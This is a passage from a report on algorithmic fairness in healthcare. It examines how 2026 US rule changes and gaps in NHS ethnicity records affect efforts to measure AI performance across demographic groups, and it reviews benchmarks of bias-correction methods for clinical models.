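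That reason became weaker in 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a rule published on 22 April, and effective from 21 July, removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The rule kept the ban on asking about race, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and put new limits on special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to disadvantaged groups. Lenders may ask about race to decide who is eligible for these programmes, so the new limits remove one of the few lawful ways to collect it. It is also less clear now whether a lender may use a self-test to study a disparity that Regulation B no longer treats as a violation.

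Two groups of plaintiffs have challenged the rule. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) describes a suit that two non-profit organisations and two consultancies filed in Washington on 27 May. They argue that the rule is arbitrary, exceeds the CFPB's authority and was adopted without the required procedures. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle at that point as ongoing. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep measuring disparities, because disparate-impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

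### Health care in the United States

American hospitals routinely ask patients about race, and no equivalent of Regulation B stops them. The legal limits concern how hospitals treat patients. According to a notice from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026), Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal funds. Nearly every hospital receives such funds.

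A rule the department issued in May 2024 applies this ban to hospitals' use of patient care decision support tools. The term covers anything that supports clinical decisions, from an AI system to a paper flowchart. Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule does not ban these inputs.

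The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so it can miss some of the most important cases. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used age and sex but not race, and a model that reads only X-rays has no demographic input at all. The general ban on discrimination still covers the X-ray model, but the rule does not require a hospital to compare the model's error rates between groups. A hospital could review every tool that uses race as an input without discovering that its X-ray model misses more disease in Black patients.

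The rule's provisions on decision support tools appear to remain in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The ruling did not concern race, age or disability. HHS (2026) informed hospitals of the decision the following June and said that core protections remained in effect.

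A separate change has reduced the pressure to look for unequal results. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. On 23 July 2026, HHS announced the removal of disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations. It argued that the old rules went beyond the statute and encouraged organisations to balance outcomes by race to avoid investigation. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change took effect at once, without prior public comment. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped private individuals from suing under this kind of Title VI regulation, so government enforcement was the main threat to a hospital whose neutral policy produced unequal results.

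Statistics by race still have some legal relevance, because HHS will consider disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. The effect on Section 1557 is uncertain, because that law borrows its ban on race discrimination and its means of enforcement from Title VI. The department's objection to racial balancing applies to what an organisation might do after measuring a gap, not to measuring it. A repair like the one Obermeyer and colleagues tested sets no target for any group.

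Hospitals can also set their own requirements. Runquist examines how such efforts might hold up as federal requirements narrow, and offers health systems a checklist for auditing tools before buying them and sample clauses for supplier contracts. A hospital could use a contract to require a supplier to report a model's error rates by race, but it would need reliable race data to check those rates on its own patients.

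## Does medicine already have the demographic data it needs?

A bank that wants to compare its decisions by race usually has to start collecting data, whereas a hospital can often look in its own records. Tan and colleagues use this difference to justify their method, concluding that using sensitive attributes is "practical in medical contexts where they are routinely collected". Whether they are right depends on the attribute and on who needs the data, since the company that builds a model rarely has the hospital's full records.

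### The argument from routine recording

Hospitals collect patients' age and sex, and often their ethnicity, for reasons unrelated to AI. Their staff already have a duty of confidentiality, and the legal obstacles are generally smaller than in lending. A hospital that compares a model's results between groups reuses this data. Patients may not expect that use, but it adds less risk for them than collecting new data would.

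Some attributes also affect diagnosis and treatment. Liu and colleagues give the example of the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, a score used to help decide who receives a liver transplant. It uses creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how well the kidneys work. Women typically have less creatinine than men, but the score applies the same standard to both. It therefore tends to underestimate kidney problems in women, which lowers their chance of a transplant. Investigators could not have measured this effect without knowing which patients were women.

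If nobody notices that a model works badly for one group, cancers in that group may go untreated. Tan and colleagues trained an ordinary model to recognise malignant skin lesions. Its overall AUC was 0.84, but differed by 0.13 between younger and older patients.

The same experiments show a limit of the argument. Tan and colleagues compared results by sex and race for chest X-rays and eye scans. For skin lesions, they compared results only by sex and age, not by skin tone, which is the most obvious concern for a model that analyzes photographs of skin.

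### Age and sex

Hospitals nearly always record a patient's age and sex. They use both to identify patients, choose doses and interpret test results, so staff have a practical reason to notice a missing or wrong entry. For these two attributes, there is a strong argument that routine records already supply the data needed.

Sex is the less straightforward of the two. A single field may contain a patient's sex at birth, legal sex or gender identity, and a developer who receives only "M" or "F" may not know which. For a transgender patient, which one is recorded could affect how a doctor should read a blood test. Liu and colleagues had to count sex and gender together in their review because the papers they covered often used the terms imprecisely. They also counted race and ethnicity together.

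### Missing and conflicting records of ethnicity

Records of race and ethnicity are much less reliable. NHS England's *Ethnicity Recording Improvement Plan*, published in October 2025, includes an analysis of five sets of records from hospitals and community services. Across England, between 18% and 32% of records had no valid ethnicity, depending on the type of care. The table shows the share of records with a valid ethnicity in 2023/24.

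| Type of care | NHS providers | Independent providers | Local authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient | 86.1% | 51.8% | – |
| Emergency | 84.3% | 51.5% | – |
| Outpatient | 77.1% | 30.6% | – |
| Community | 71.6% | 51.6% | 81.5% |
| Mental health | 74.6% | 69.3% | 27.6% |

Since 2020, the inpatient, outpatient and emergency records have become less complete. The Strategy Unit (2026), which carried out the analysis, reports similar figures for 2024/25, with ethnicity missing from about 18% of emergency records and 32% of community records.

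These gaps are unlikely to be random. NHS England says the largest gaps and inaccuracies are often in communities that already face the greatest disadvantage. Some people decline to answer because they distrust the health service or fear discrimination. In other cases, staff feel awkward about asking, or a patient in an emergency cannot answer. A hospital could tolerate gaps of this size if they were random. In the screening example, losing a fifth of the labels at random would leave about 32 of the 40 sick patients in group B with labels, and the margin of error would rise only from 15 to 17 percentage points.

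The entries that do exist often conflict. Among people with a valid ethnicity in more than one set of records, NHS England found that only 44% had the same ethnicity each time, 26% had a different one each time, and 31% had a mixture of matching and conflicting entries. A person's sense of identity can change, but the plan also attributes the conflicts to inconsistent codes and to staff recording ethnicity by looking at the patient, a practice it tells hospitals to stop. Until they do, some group labels in medical records will be guesses, and developers will have no way to tell which ones.

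Errors are also more common in some groups than in others. Researchers linked NHS records to the 2021 census, in which people state their own ethnicity or a household member states it for them. The two sources agreed closely for White British people but poorly for some small groups, such as Gypsies and Irish Travellers. A hospital could therefore have accurate ethnicity labels for most of its patients and still be unable to measure how well a model works for a small minority.

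Tsalidis (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, warns that developers may be training medical AI on inaccurate or incomplete race data. One proposed remedy is for developers to guarantee the quality of these data, which would give them a reason to check the data before using them. A company that receives old records from several hospitals would find this hard to do, because it cannot ask the patients to confirm their race.

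### Categories that are too broad

Some conflicts would disappear if the hospital merged similar categories. A patient recorded as Black Caribbean in one place and "any other Black background" in another would then be recorded as Black in both. Researchers often merge categories this way, partly to get larger groups. According to Medical Xpress (2024), NHS hospitals have 19 codes for ethnicity and family doctors can choose from 489, but researchers typically reduce them to five or six groups. The figures come from a project that Oxford University describes as the first to study NHS ethnicity data in full detail.

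Merging groups can hide a serious failure. Suppose group B in the screening example consists of two communities, each with 20 sick patients. If the model finds 18 of the sick patients in one community and 6 in the other, its sensitivity is 90% in the first and 30% in the second, but the hospital sees 60% for group B as a whole.

*Coarse Race Data Conceals Disparities in Clinical Risk Score Performance* (Movva et al., 2023) tested five risk scores on about 418,000 emergency department visits and compared their performance across 26 detailed racial groups. Performance often varied more within a broad category, such as "Asian", than between broad categories. A hospital that found equal results for Asian, Black and White patients could therefore miss most of the variation.

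Detailed categories need more data. With 20 sick patients in each community, the margin of error for a sensitivity of 60% is about 21 percentage points, so the hospital might need to combine several years of records. It can merge detailed categories when a group is too small to analyse, but it cannot recover detail that nobody recorded.

Even the detailed codes leave some people out. Most NHS systems still use categories from the 2001 census. NHS England says current data do not represent Jewish people or Gypsy, Roma and Traveller communities well. It plans to introduce a modern classification, but the work was still under way in March 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department of Health and Social Care* (2026).

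### Attributes that records often lack

The argument that hospitals already record demographic data routinely is weakest for attributes they have no standard way to record, such as skin tone. Skin tone matters beyond dermatology because pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, can be less accurate on darker skin. Hospital records rarely include it, and race is a poor substitute because people of the same race can have very different skin tones.

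Income and disability are also hard to find in a typical record. Hospitals may know a patient's insurance or postcode, but income estimated from either is an inferred group label, with the problems described earlier. A record may list many diagnoses without stating whether the patient is disabled. Language is easier to find because staff need to know when to book an interpreter, but a note that a patient needed one may not reach a developer. Many hospitals do not ask about gender identity.

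Researchers tend to study the data that already exist. Of the 467 papers on clinical AI fairness that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 308 used only public datasets. The papers used 241 public datasets, but only 15 appeared in five or more papers. An attribute missing from those few datasets is likely to receive little attention, however much it matters to patients. Religion and sexual orientation each appeared in only one paper.

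National rules also differ. French law allows organisations to record race or ethnicity only in narrow circumstances, and French hospitals do not routinely record either. A developer could test a model on American patients and then sell it in France, but the results might not hold for French patients. The hospital that bought the model would have no race or ethnicity data to check this.

### What reaches developers and buyers

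Even when hospitals keep good demographic records, developers may not receive them. Hospitals often remove personal details before they release images, and the people who assemble a public dataset may not ask for demographics. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) cites a study of 23 public collections of chest X-rays in which only 17% reported race or ethnicity. Cost can also be an obstacle, since the Race Equality Foundation notes that a licence to use one UK database of health records for a single study costs at least £15,000. A large company can afford that, but a community group that wants to check its results may not be able to.

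*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) examines what buyers of radiology software can learn from published research. It covers 545 studies that tested 252 commercial products on patients, and records whether each study reported how many patients were in each demographic group and how well the product performed for each group.

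| Attribute | Studies giving the number of patients in each group | Studies also giving performance for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 of 453 | 59 |
| Age | 79 of 545 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 | 8 |
| Any of the three | 392 of 545 | 77 |

The row for sex leaves out 92 studies of organs such as the breast or prostate, where comparing men and women would make little sense. The 77 studies in the last row cover 52 products. For the other 200 products, a hospital could not find a study that gave both figures for any of the three attributes.

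Hospitals almost always know how old their patients are, but only 14% of the studies divided patients into age groups and gave the size of each. Missing records cannot explain most of this gap. The researchers either did not receive the ages or did not use them in this way. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found a similar pattern in research on eye disease. Of 268 studies published between 2020 and 2023, 122 reported patients' sex, 35 reported gender, and 96 reported race, ethnicity or ancestry.

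Walston and colleagues also calculated how badly a product could serve a group without this being visible in its overall sensitivity. The worst case is that every missed patient belongs to that group. If the overall sensitivity is S and the group makes up a share x of the sick patients, the group's sensitivity could be as low as

1 − (1 − S)/x,

or zero if the result is negative. The most studied product, which reads chest X-rays, had an average sensitivity of 84%, and on average 47% of the patients in the studies were women. If women also made up 47% of the sick patients, sensitivity for women could be as low as 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%. For a group that made up 14% of the sick patients, it could be zero. These figures are limits rather than estimates, and they do not show that the product works badly for anyone.

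Many studies are too small to compare groups reliably, even if they published results by group. For a tuberculosis product with a sensitivity of 90%, the researchers estimated that a study needs 139 people with the disease in each sex to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. If one in ten people tested has tuberculosis, the study needs about 2,800 people in all. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets may have been too small to compare men with women.

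Reporting has not clearly improved. More recent studies were not significantly more likely to give performance by group, and manufacturer-funded studies did no better or worse than others. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), which announced the findings in September 2026, says the lack of progress has persisted despite demands for better reporting. The researchers searched for studies in November 2024, so their figures don't include anything published since then.

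### What device makers show the regulator

A manufacturer may have tested its product on different groups but shown the results only to a regulator. Walston and colleagues point out that regulators do not require companies to publish the evidence they submit. They add that approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) indicates that a product works for its intended use, but not that it is safe and unbiased for each group of patients.

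There is little public evidence behind these approvals. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. Most of the studies observed small groups of similar patients, and many excluded vulnerable people.

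There are few trials partly because a manufacturer can often obtain FDA clearance by showing that its device is similar enough to one already on the market, which may not require a new trial. Lunde's figures cover trials and do not count how many companies gave the FDA results by sex, age or race. But with so few trials, and little comparison between groups in existing studies, a hospital cannot assume that anyone has checked a cleared device for a performance gap between groups.

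### Proposals for better data

The STANDING Together recommendations, published in December 2024, address the loss of information between the hospital and the developer. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the 29 recommendations. Under these recommendations, the people who assemble a health dataset should describe who is in it, how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity, and which groups are missing or poorly represented. Developers who use the dataset should identify groups that their model might harm and test how well it performs for those groups.

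According to the recommendations, every dataset has limitations, and people should treat a failure to disclose them as a further limitation. The recommendations could help a developer avoid mistaking a guess by hospital staff for a patient's own answer. But they cannot supply data that the hospital never collected, and they are voluntary.

The NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent body that works on ethnic inequalities in health, published *Towards Trustworthy, Equitable AI in the NHS* after a meeting of experts in July 2026. In *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026), it calls for racial equity to be part of all AI in the NHS and for patients from diverse communities to be involved early. The observatory wants these requirements to be compulsory, according to *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body* (Bone, 2026).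 Involving patients early could improve the records as well as the models, since some patients withhold their ethnicity because nobody has explained what the information is for.

Hospitals can improve their records fairly quickly. NHS England describes a community health trust in London where staff disagreed about who should ask patients their ethnicity and did not know how to enter the answers. The trust gave them a script, a training video and figures on their progress, and the share of complete records rose from 78% to 93%. A network of 22 neonatal units in north-west England raised its share from 70% to 90% by making the question part of routine care. These figures do not measure how many of the new entries match what patients would say about themselves.

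Smaller hospitals may find even this difficult. Runquist therefore proposes a tiered approach in the United States, with separate expectations for small hospitals and for those that mainly treat poor or uninsured patients. Runquist also notes that most of the evidence on racial bias in American medical AI concerns Black patients, and that the evidence for other groups has gaps.

US federal policy has expanded the collection of data on race and ethnicity but restricted it on gender identity. In March 2024, the government revised its standard for race and ethnicity, adding a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent and asking agencies to collect more detailed categories by default. Agencies had until 2029 to comply. In January 2025, an executive order told agencies to stop asking about gender identity on their forms. The order does not apply to hospitals' own records,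 but it makes gender identity harder to study in national data, and hospitals that do not ask about it cannot use their own records instead.

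## Do corrections that use recorded attributes help patients?

A hospital with complete demographic records still needs evidence that correcting its models with them will help. Researchers test corrections by running models on past scans and records and counting the mistakes. None of the experiments below followed patients to see whether a corrected model led to better care, so they can show only whether predictions improve for the patients whose predictions were poor.

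### Levelling down in clinical models

The early results were discouraging. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, added fairness penalties to models that predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. They used records of about 199,000 patients from Stanford's hospitals, 8 million from a US insurance database and 26,000 from an intensive care database. They tried six kinds of penalty at ten strengths for each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute.

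Without a penalty, the readmission model for Stanford had an AUC of 0.78 for Asian patients, 0.77 for Hispanic patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.66 for Black patients. Stronger penalties for violating equalized odds or equal opportunity made predictions worse for every group, with few exceptions, and usually made the models less well calibrated. The strongest penalty for violating equal opportunity between men and women left the readmission model further from equal opportunity than before.

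Penalties for violating demographic parity had more varied effects, and predictions improved for a few groups. In the readmission model, for example, the AUC for Black patients rose from 0.66 to 0.69. This difference could be due to chance, because the test set held only a tenth of the patients. It would have included about 780 Black patients, of whom about 45 were readmitted within 30 days.

Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may reduce accuracy more than constraints like those Agarwal and colleagues use. They also argue that fairness measures mean little unless developers know what a prediction will lead to. For example, a false alarm about readmission does the patient little harm if it prompts a follow-up call, but more if it delays discharge.

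Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, found the same pattern in medical images. They trained models to recognise fractures, collapsed lungs and X-rays with no abnormality, and compared the results by race, sex and age. They gradually increased the penalty in three methods that penalise violations of equalized odds. No group's results improved on any measure of overall performance, and any gain in sensitivity came with more false alarms. A strong penalty closed the gaps in error rates, but only after the AUC had fallen sharply.

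Methods that aim to help the worst-served group avoided this problem but achieved little. Group DRO, Just Train Twice and adversarial reweighting did no better than showing the model equal numbers of images from each group. Balancing the data sometimes improved on ordinary training, but it also requires group labels for the training images. The result therefore supports using a simpler correction, but doesn't support doing without the attribute.

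Some of the measured gap may come from errors in the recorded diagnoses, which a program extracted from radiologists' written reports using fixed rules. In an earlier check against radiologists' own labels, the program had an F1 score of only 54.3% for "no finding" on one of the two X-ray collections. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect program would score 100%. If the program makes more mistakes on one group's reports, a correction may fit the model to those mistakes. To investigate, Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist relabel 1,200 reports. They recommend finding the cause of a gap before trying to close it.

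### Ten corrections compared with ordinary training

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared ordinary training with ten other methods, including resampling, adversarial training and group DRO. The comparison used more than 7,000 models trained on ten collections of medical images, including X-rays, brain scans, eye scans and skin photographs. No other method was significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUC, worst-group AUC or the gap between groups.

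The researchers ranked all 11 methods on each of 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, then compared their average ranks. This test was demanding because, under the standard formula, a method had to rank more than three places above ordinary training on average for the difference to be statistically significant. Some datasets were also very small, including one with 110 brain scans, which makes the rankings less reliable. The result rules out a large and consistent advantage for any of the methods, but some may have helped on particular datasets.

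Zong and colleagues suggest that the corrections struggled because unfairness in medical images usually has several causes at once. A group may have too few images, less accurate diagnoses and scans from different equipment, and resampling, for example, addresses only the shortage of images. SWAD ranked highest for both overall and worst-group AUC. It averages many versions of a model saved during training and does not use the sensitive attribute.

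SWAD tended to improve results for every group but sometimes widened the gap between them. Zong and colleagues think a wider gap can be acceptable in diagnosis, where helping one patient need not harm another, and suggest judging such models by their results for the group with the worst performance. They give more weight to equality between groups when patients compete for scarce resources, such as intensive care beds.

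Group labels made a clearer difference when the researchers used them to choose between models. They compared several rules for picking a model produced by ordinary training. One rule picked the model with the highest overall AUC on the validation set. Another considered only models in which no group could do better without another doing worse, and picked the one with the highest worst-group AUC. The second rule significantly improved worst-group AUC without significantly reducing overall AUC. A hospital can get this benefit without using a corrective training method or knowing new patients' groups.

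These benchmarks tested fairly small networks. *FairMedFM* (2024) extended the comparison to 20 foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. It found that existing corrections still had limited effect. Some newer methods have done better, such as FairDi in the experiments by Masroor and colleagues described earlier.

### Gaps at the decision threshold

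Two groups can have similar AUCs and still receive very different decisions at a shared threshold, as in the chest X-ray models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, designed a penalty for this problem. At each step of training, the method does the following:

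1. It takes a small batch of images and calculates the average predicted probability of disease for sick patients and for healthy patients in every group, whether defined by age, race or sex.
2. It finds the group whose sick patients have the lowest average, because the model is most likely to miss disease in that group. It also finds the group whose healthy patients have the highest average, because they are most likely to get false alarms.
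3. It penalises the model if those sick patients do not score clearly above healthy patients in general, or if those healthy patients do not score clearly below sick patients in general.

The method can focus on a different group in each batch, so it can handle several attributes without dividing patients into small subgroups such as older Black women. It needs group labels only during training.

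The researchers measured disparity between groups as

1 − ½ · (lowest true-positive rate / highest true-positive rate + lowest false-positive rate / highest false-positive rate).

The score is 0 if equalized odds holds. In the screening example, it would be 1 − ½ · (60/80 + 10/10) = 0.125. The table gives the average disparity across age, race and sex for detecting glaucoma in 3,300 eye scans and for detecting three conditions in 82,282 chest X-rays. The researchers ran each experiment six times.

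| Training method | Eye scans: disparity | Eye scans: change in AUC | X-rays: disparity | X-rays: change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.354 | – | 0.254 | – |
| Group DRO | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.273 | −0.061 | 0.156 | −0.015 |
| Adversarial | 0.290 | −0.008 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| New penalty | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

On the X-rays, the older methods also reduced the disparity considerably. This is consistent with the 2022 benchmarks, which compared methods mainly by AUC, because every correction in the table lowered the AUC slightly. The methods seem better at evening out decisions at a given threshold than at helping a model tell sick patients from healthy ones.

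A disparity score can improve because a model got worse for the better-served groups, even if the worst-served group gained nothing. A hospital considering the new penalty would therefore want to see each group's sensitivity and false-positive rate, as well as the ratios between groups.

### Groups that lose by reporting their attributes

Another way to use recorded attributes is to give them to the model as inputs. This usually improves average accuracy, but it can make predictions worse for some groups. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients in each of four groups and no useful information apart from age and sex.

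| Group | Sick | Mistakes if the model ignores age and sex | Mistakes if it adds points for each | Mistakes if it treats each group separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Younger men | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Older women | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Older men | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| All | 190 | 190 | 130 | 110 |

A model that does not use age or sex makes the fewest mistakes by predicting that everyone is healthy. A simple model that uses them might add points for being male and points for being older, and flag anyone with enough points as ill. To flag younger men and older women, either set of points must be enough on its own, so the model also flags older men, who receive both. Using age and sex reduces the total number of mistakes from 190 to 130 but raises the number for older men from 40 to 60, so the information these patients gave the hospital made their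 own predictions less accurate.

*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) examined how often this happens in clinical prediction and found that models with group attributes as inputs often fail to improve predictions for some of the groups that provide the data. Developers can check for the problem by training one additional model without those attributes and comparing the two models' mistakes group by group. In the example, comparison with a model that ignores age and sex would reveal the harm to older men. This check is a sensible minimum requirement, since a group that gains nothing has little reason to share its data.

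### Fairness without harm

Researchers use the phrase "fairness without harm" for corrections that leave no group worse off. Write R_g for the error rate in group g. A corrected system meets this condition if

R_g(corrected system) ≤ R_g(model from ordinary training) for every group g.

The condition rules out levelling down but does not require the gap to close. The gap can grow if the better-served group gains more than the others.

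In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) argue that if a medical model treats groups differently, it should do so in the interest of each group. They train a separate model, or "decoupled classifier", for each group, and aim for most members of the group to prefer their own model to the alternatives. This aim is expressed in two conditions, rationality and envy-freeness, which *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* later adapted to learned groups.

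The main difficulty with separate models is that each one learns from less data. In the screening example, a model for group B would have only 200 patients, 40 of them sick. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with transfer learning, which lets the model for a small group also learn from other groups' data.

A hospital can also choose the best model for each group. Of the two screening models compared earlier, the first found 128 of the 160 sick patients in group A and 24 of the 40 in group B, while the second found 120 and 30. Using the first model for group A and the second for group B would find 158 sick patients, more than either model alone. This comparison assumes that the two models raise similar numbers of false alarms. The hospital would also need every new patient's group label, and its choice for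 group B would rest on a difference of only six patients.

### Choosing between expert and pooled models

The method by Tan and colleagues, called FairSDE, combines separate models with this kind of choice. It was designed for medical images, where they found that simply training separate classifiers often fails. It works as follows:

1. The developer trains a pooled model on all patients in the ordinary way. This model sets the standard that every group must at least match.
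2. A second network learns to turn each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, that reveals the patient's group. Adversarial training does the opposite and tries to hide the group.
3. For each combination of group and diagnosis, such as older patients with malignant lesions, training learns a central point. It pulls the representations of matching images towards that point and pushes others away.
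4. Each group gets its own small classifier, trained on that group's representations. The network and the classifier together form the group's "expert".
5. The developer compares the expert with the pooled model on the validation set and decides which one to use for each group.

There are two rules for the last step. The simpler one takes whichever model performs better for each group. The other looks for the combination of models that minimises

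Δ − λ · Σ p_g · α_g, subject to α_g ≥ α_g(pooled) for every group g,

where α_g is the performance of the chosen model in group g, p_g is the group's share of patients, Δ is the largest gap between groups, and λ sets the weight of overall performance. A solution always exists, because using the pooled model for everyone meets the condition.

The table gives some of the results, averaged over three runs. FSCL+ is a competing method designed to remove group information from the representation.

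| Task and attribute | Method | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, age | Ordinary training | 0.8410 | 0.7513 | 0.1305 |
| | Separate classifiers | 0.8391 | 0.7373 | 0.1468 |
| | FairSDE | 0.8462 | 0.7603 | 0.1217 |
| Skin lesions, sex | Ordinary training | 0.8407 | 0.8278 | 0.0276 |
| | FSCL+ | 0.8218 | 0.8176 | 0.0075 |
| | FairSDE | 0.8475 | 0.8348 | 0.0265 |
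| Glaucoma, race | Ordinary training | 0.8259 | 0.7813 | 0.0658 |
| | Separate classifiers | 0.8481 | 0.8044 | 0.0717 |
| | FairSDE | 0.8283 | 0.7861 | 0.0612 |

A smaller gap between groups does not always mean better results for the worse-served group. On skin lesions, FSCL+ nearly eliminated the gap between men and women, but the worse-served sex had a lower AUC than under ordinary training. FairSDE left most of the gap in place but improved the AUC for the worse-served sex.

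The gains are small. For the worse-served age group, the AUC rose by 0.009, which means the model would correctly rank about nine more of every 1,000 random pairs of one malignant and one benign lesion from that group. The average gap between the age groups in true-positive and false-positive rates stayed at 10.4 percentage points. Results by age varied little between the three runs, but that variation does not include the uncertainty from testing on only about 1,000 photographs. The labels are also questionable, because the researchers counted basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, as benign.

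On glaucoma, plain separate classifiers did better than FairSDE in both overall and worst-group AUC. The difference was larger when the researchers divided patients by sex, with separate classifiers raising the worst-group AUC from 0.805 to 0.842 and FairSDE raising it only to 0.812. Tan and colleagues attribute the advantage of separate classifiers to the balance of the glaucoma data, which have equal numbers of Asian, Black and White patients and similar numbers of men and women. On the less balanced skin data, separate classifiers did worse than ordinary training. A developer could include them as a third candidate in the last step and use the validation set to choose.

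Choices based on the validation set can be wrong, however. The glaucoma validation set had 300 patients. In one of the three runs that grouped patients by sex, the simpler rule chose an expert that did slightly worse on the test set than the pooled model, with an AUC of 0.8366 instead of 0.8380. In another, it kept the pooled model for a group whose expert would have done better. The promise of no harm therefore holds for the validation data but only approximately for other patients, even those from the same source. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the validation set can rely on it less.

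The rule that minimises the gap can also leave a group with a less accurate model than it could have had. In the third run, one group's expert had an AUC of 0.8313 and the pooled model had 0.8202. The rule selected the pooled model because the expert would have widened the gap between the sexes. That group did no worse than under ordinary training, so the condition was met, but giving its patients the less accurate model helped nobody else. This makes the simpler rule easier to defend for diagnosis.

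### Health records, ECGs and skin lesions

Recent studies of corrections on other kinds of medical data offer mixed evidence that they help. In *Machine learning-based mortality prediction in critically ill patients with hypertension*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths in hospital among 88,084 patients with high blood pressure. They tested three ways to reduce gaps between men and women: removing features closely related to sex, penalising gaps during training, and adjusting thresholds afterwards. These methods improved fairness in models that used every available feature, but had limited effect on models that used only the 30 most important features, which had smaller gaps to begin with. A developer might therefore try a model with fewer features before adding a fairness correction.

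*Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan, 2026) reports that corrections reduced bias without loss of performance in a study of 757 people with Alzheimer's disease or milder cognitive problems, but the evidence is weak. The uncorrected logistic regression already treated men and women almost equally, so there was little bias to remove. Only about 20 women in the test set would have had Alzheimer's disease, too few to measure sensitivity precisely. For adversarial training, the researchers trained the model from 100 random starting points and reported the one with the best combination of accuracy and fairness. A hospital that trained the model once would usually get a worse result.

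Using sex as an input has a medical justification for ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity. Women's normal ECGs differ from men's in the timing and height of several waves, and doctors' reference ranges come mainly from men. *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* (Naeem, 2026) proposes a model that uses each patient's age and sex to adjust how it reads the ECG. If these are missing, the model uses average values. Naeem says this introduces no bias, but the evidence is that the average values barely change the model's internal calculations. That does not show that the model is equally accurate for men and women when their sex is missing. The paper also gives 47.5% as the share of men in the data in one place and as the share of women in another, so its figures need checking.

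Rocha and Krohling (September 2026), in *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy*, used three skin-lesion datasets that combined images with clinical information to test corrections made before, during and after training. Corrections to a finished model's outputs were consistently effective, which is encouraging for hospitals that buy models they cannot retrain. On one dataset, the top-ranked system had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each diagnosis) of 83% and came close to demographic parity by sex and by skin type.

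Demographic parity is a doubtful aim for cancer diagnosis, because even a perfect model would violate it when a disease is more common in one group. Rocha and Krohling themselves note that some cancers are more common in one sex. Equal sensitivity would be a more useful test of whether the corrections help patients.

### Moving a corrected model to another hospital

Hospitals often use models trained on other hospitals' patients. To study this, Zong and colleagues trained models on one collection of chest X-rays and tested them on another, then did the same with two collections of brain scans. Again, no correction was significantly better than ordinary training. Some corrections that had ranked above it on the original data ranked below it on the new data.

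In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether models use demographic information as a shortcut to a diagnosis, and what happens when developers correct for this. They used six collections of chest X-rays from around the world, as well as skin and eye images. The corrections closed gaps between demographic groups on data from the original source, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest elsewhere. Models whose internal representations contained less demographic information tended to remain fairer in new settings.

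This is a possible concern for FairSDE, which is designed to encode the patient's group in its representations. Tan and colleagues tested it only on data from the same source as the training data, so nobody knows whether its gains would hold on data from elsewhere. A hospital that received both the experts and the pooled model could at least repeat the last step on its own patients without retraining anything, but it would need reliable diagnoses and group labels for enough patients in every group.

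## Should race be an input to clinical risk tools?

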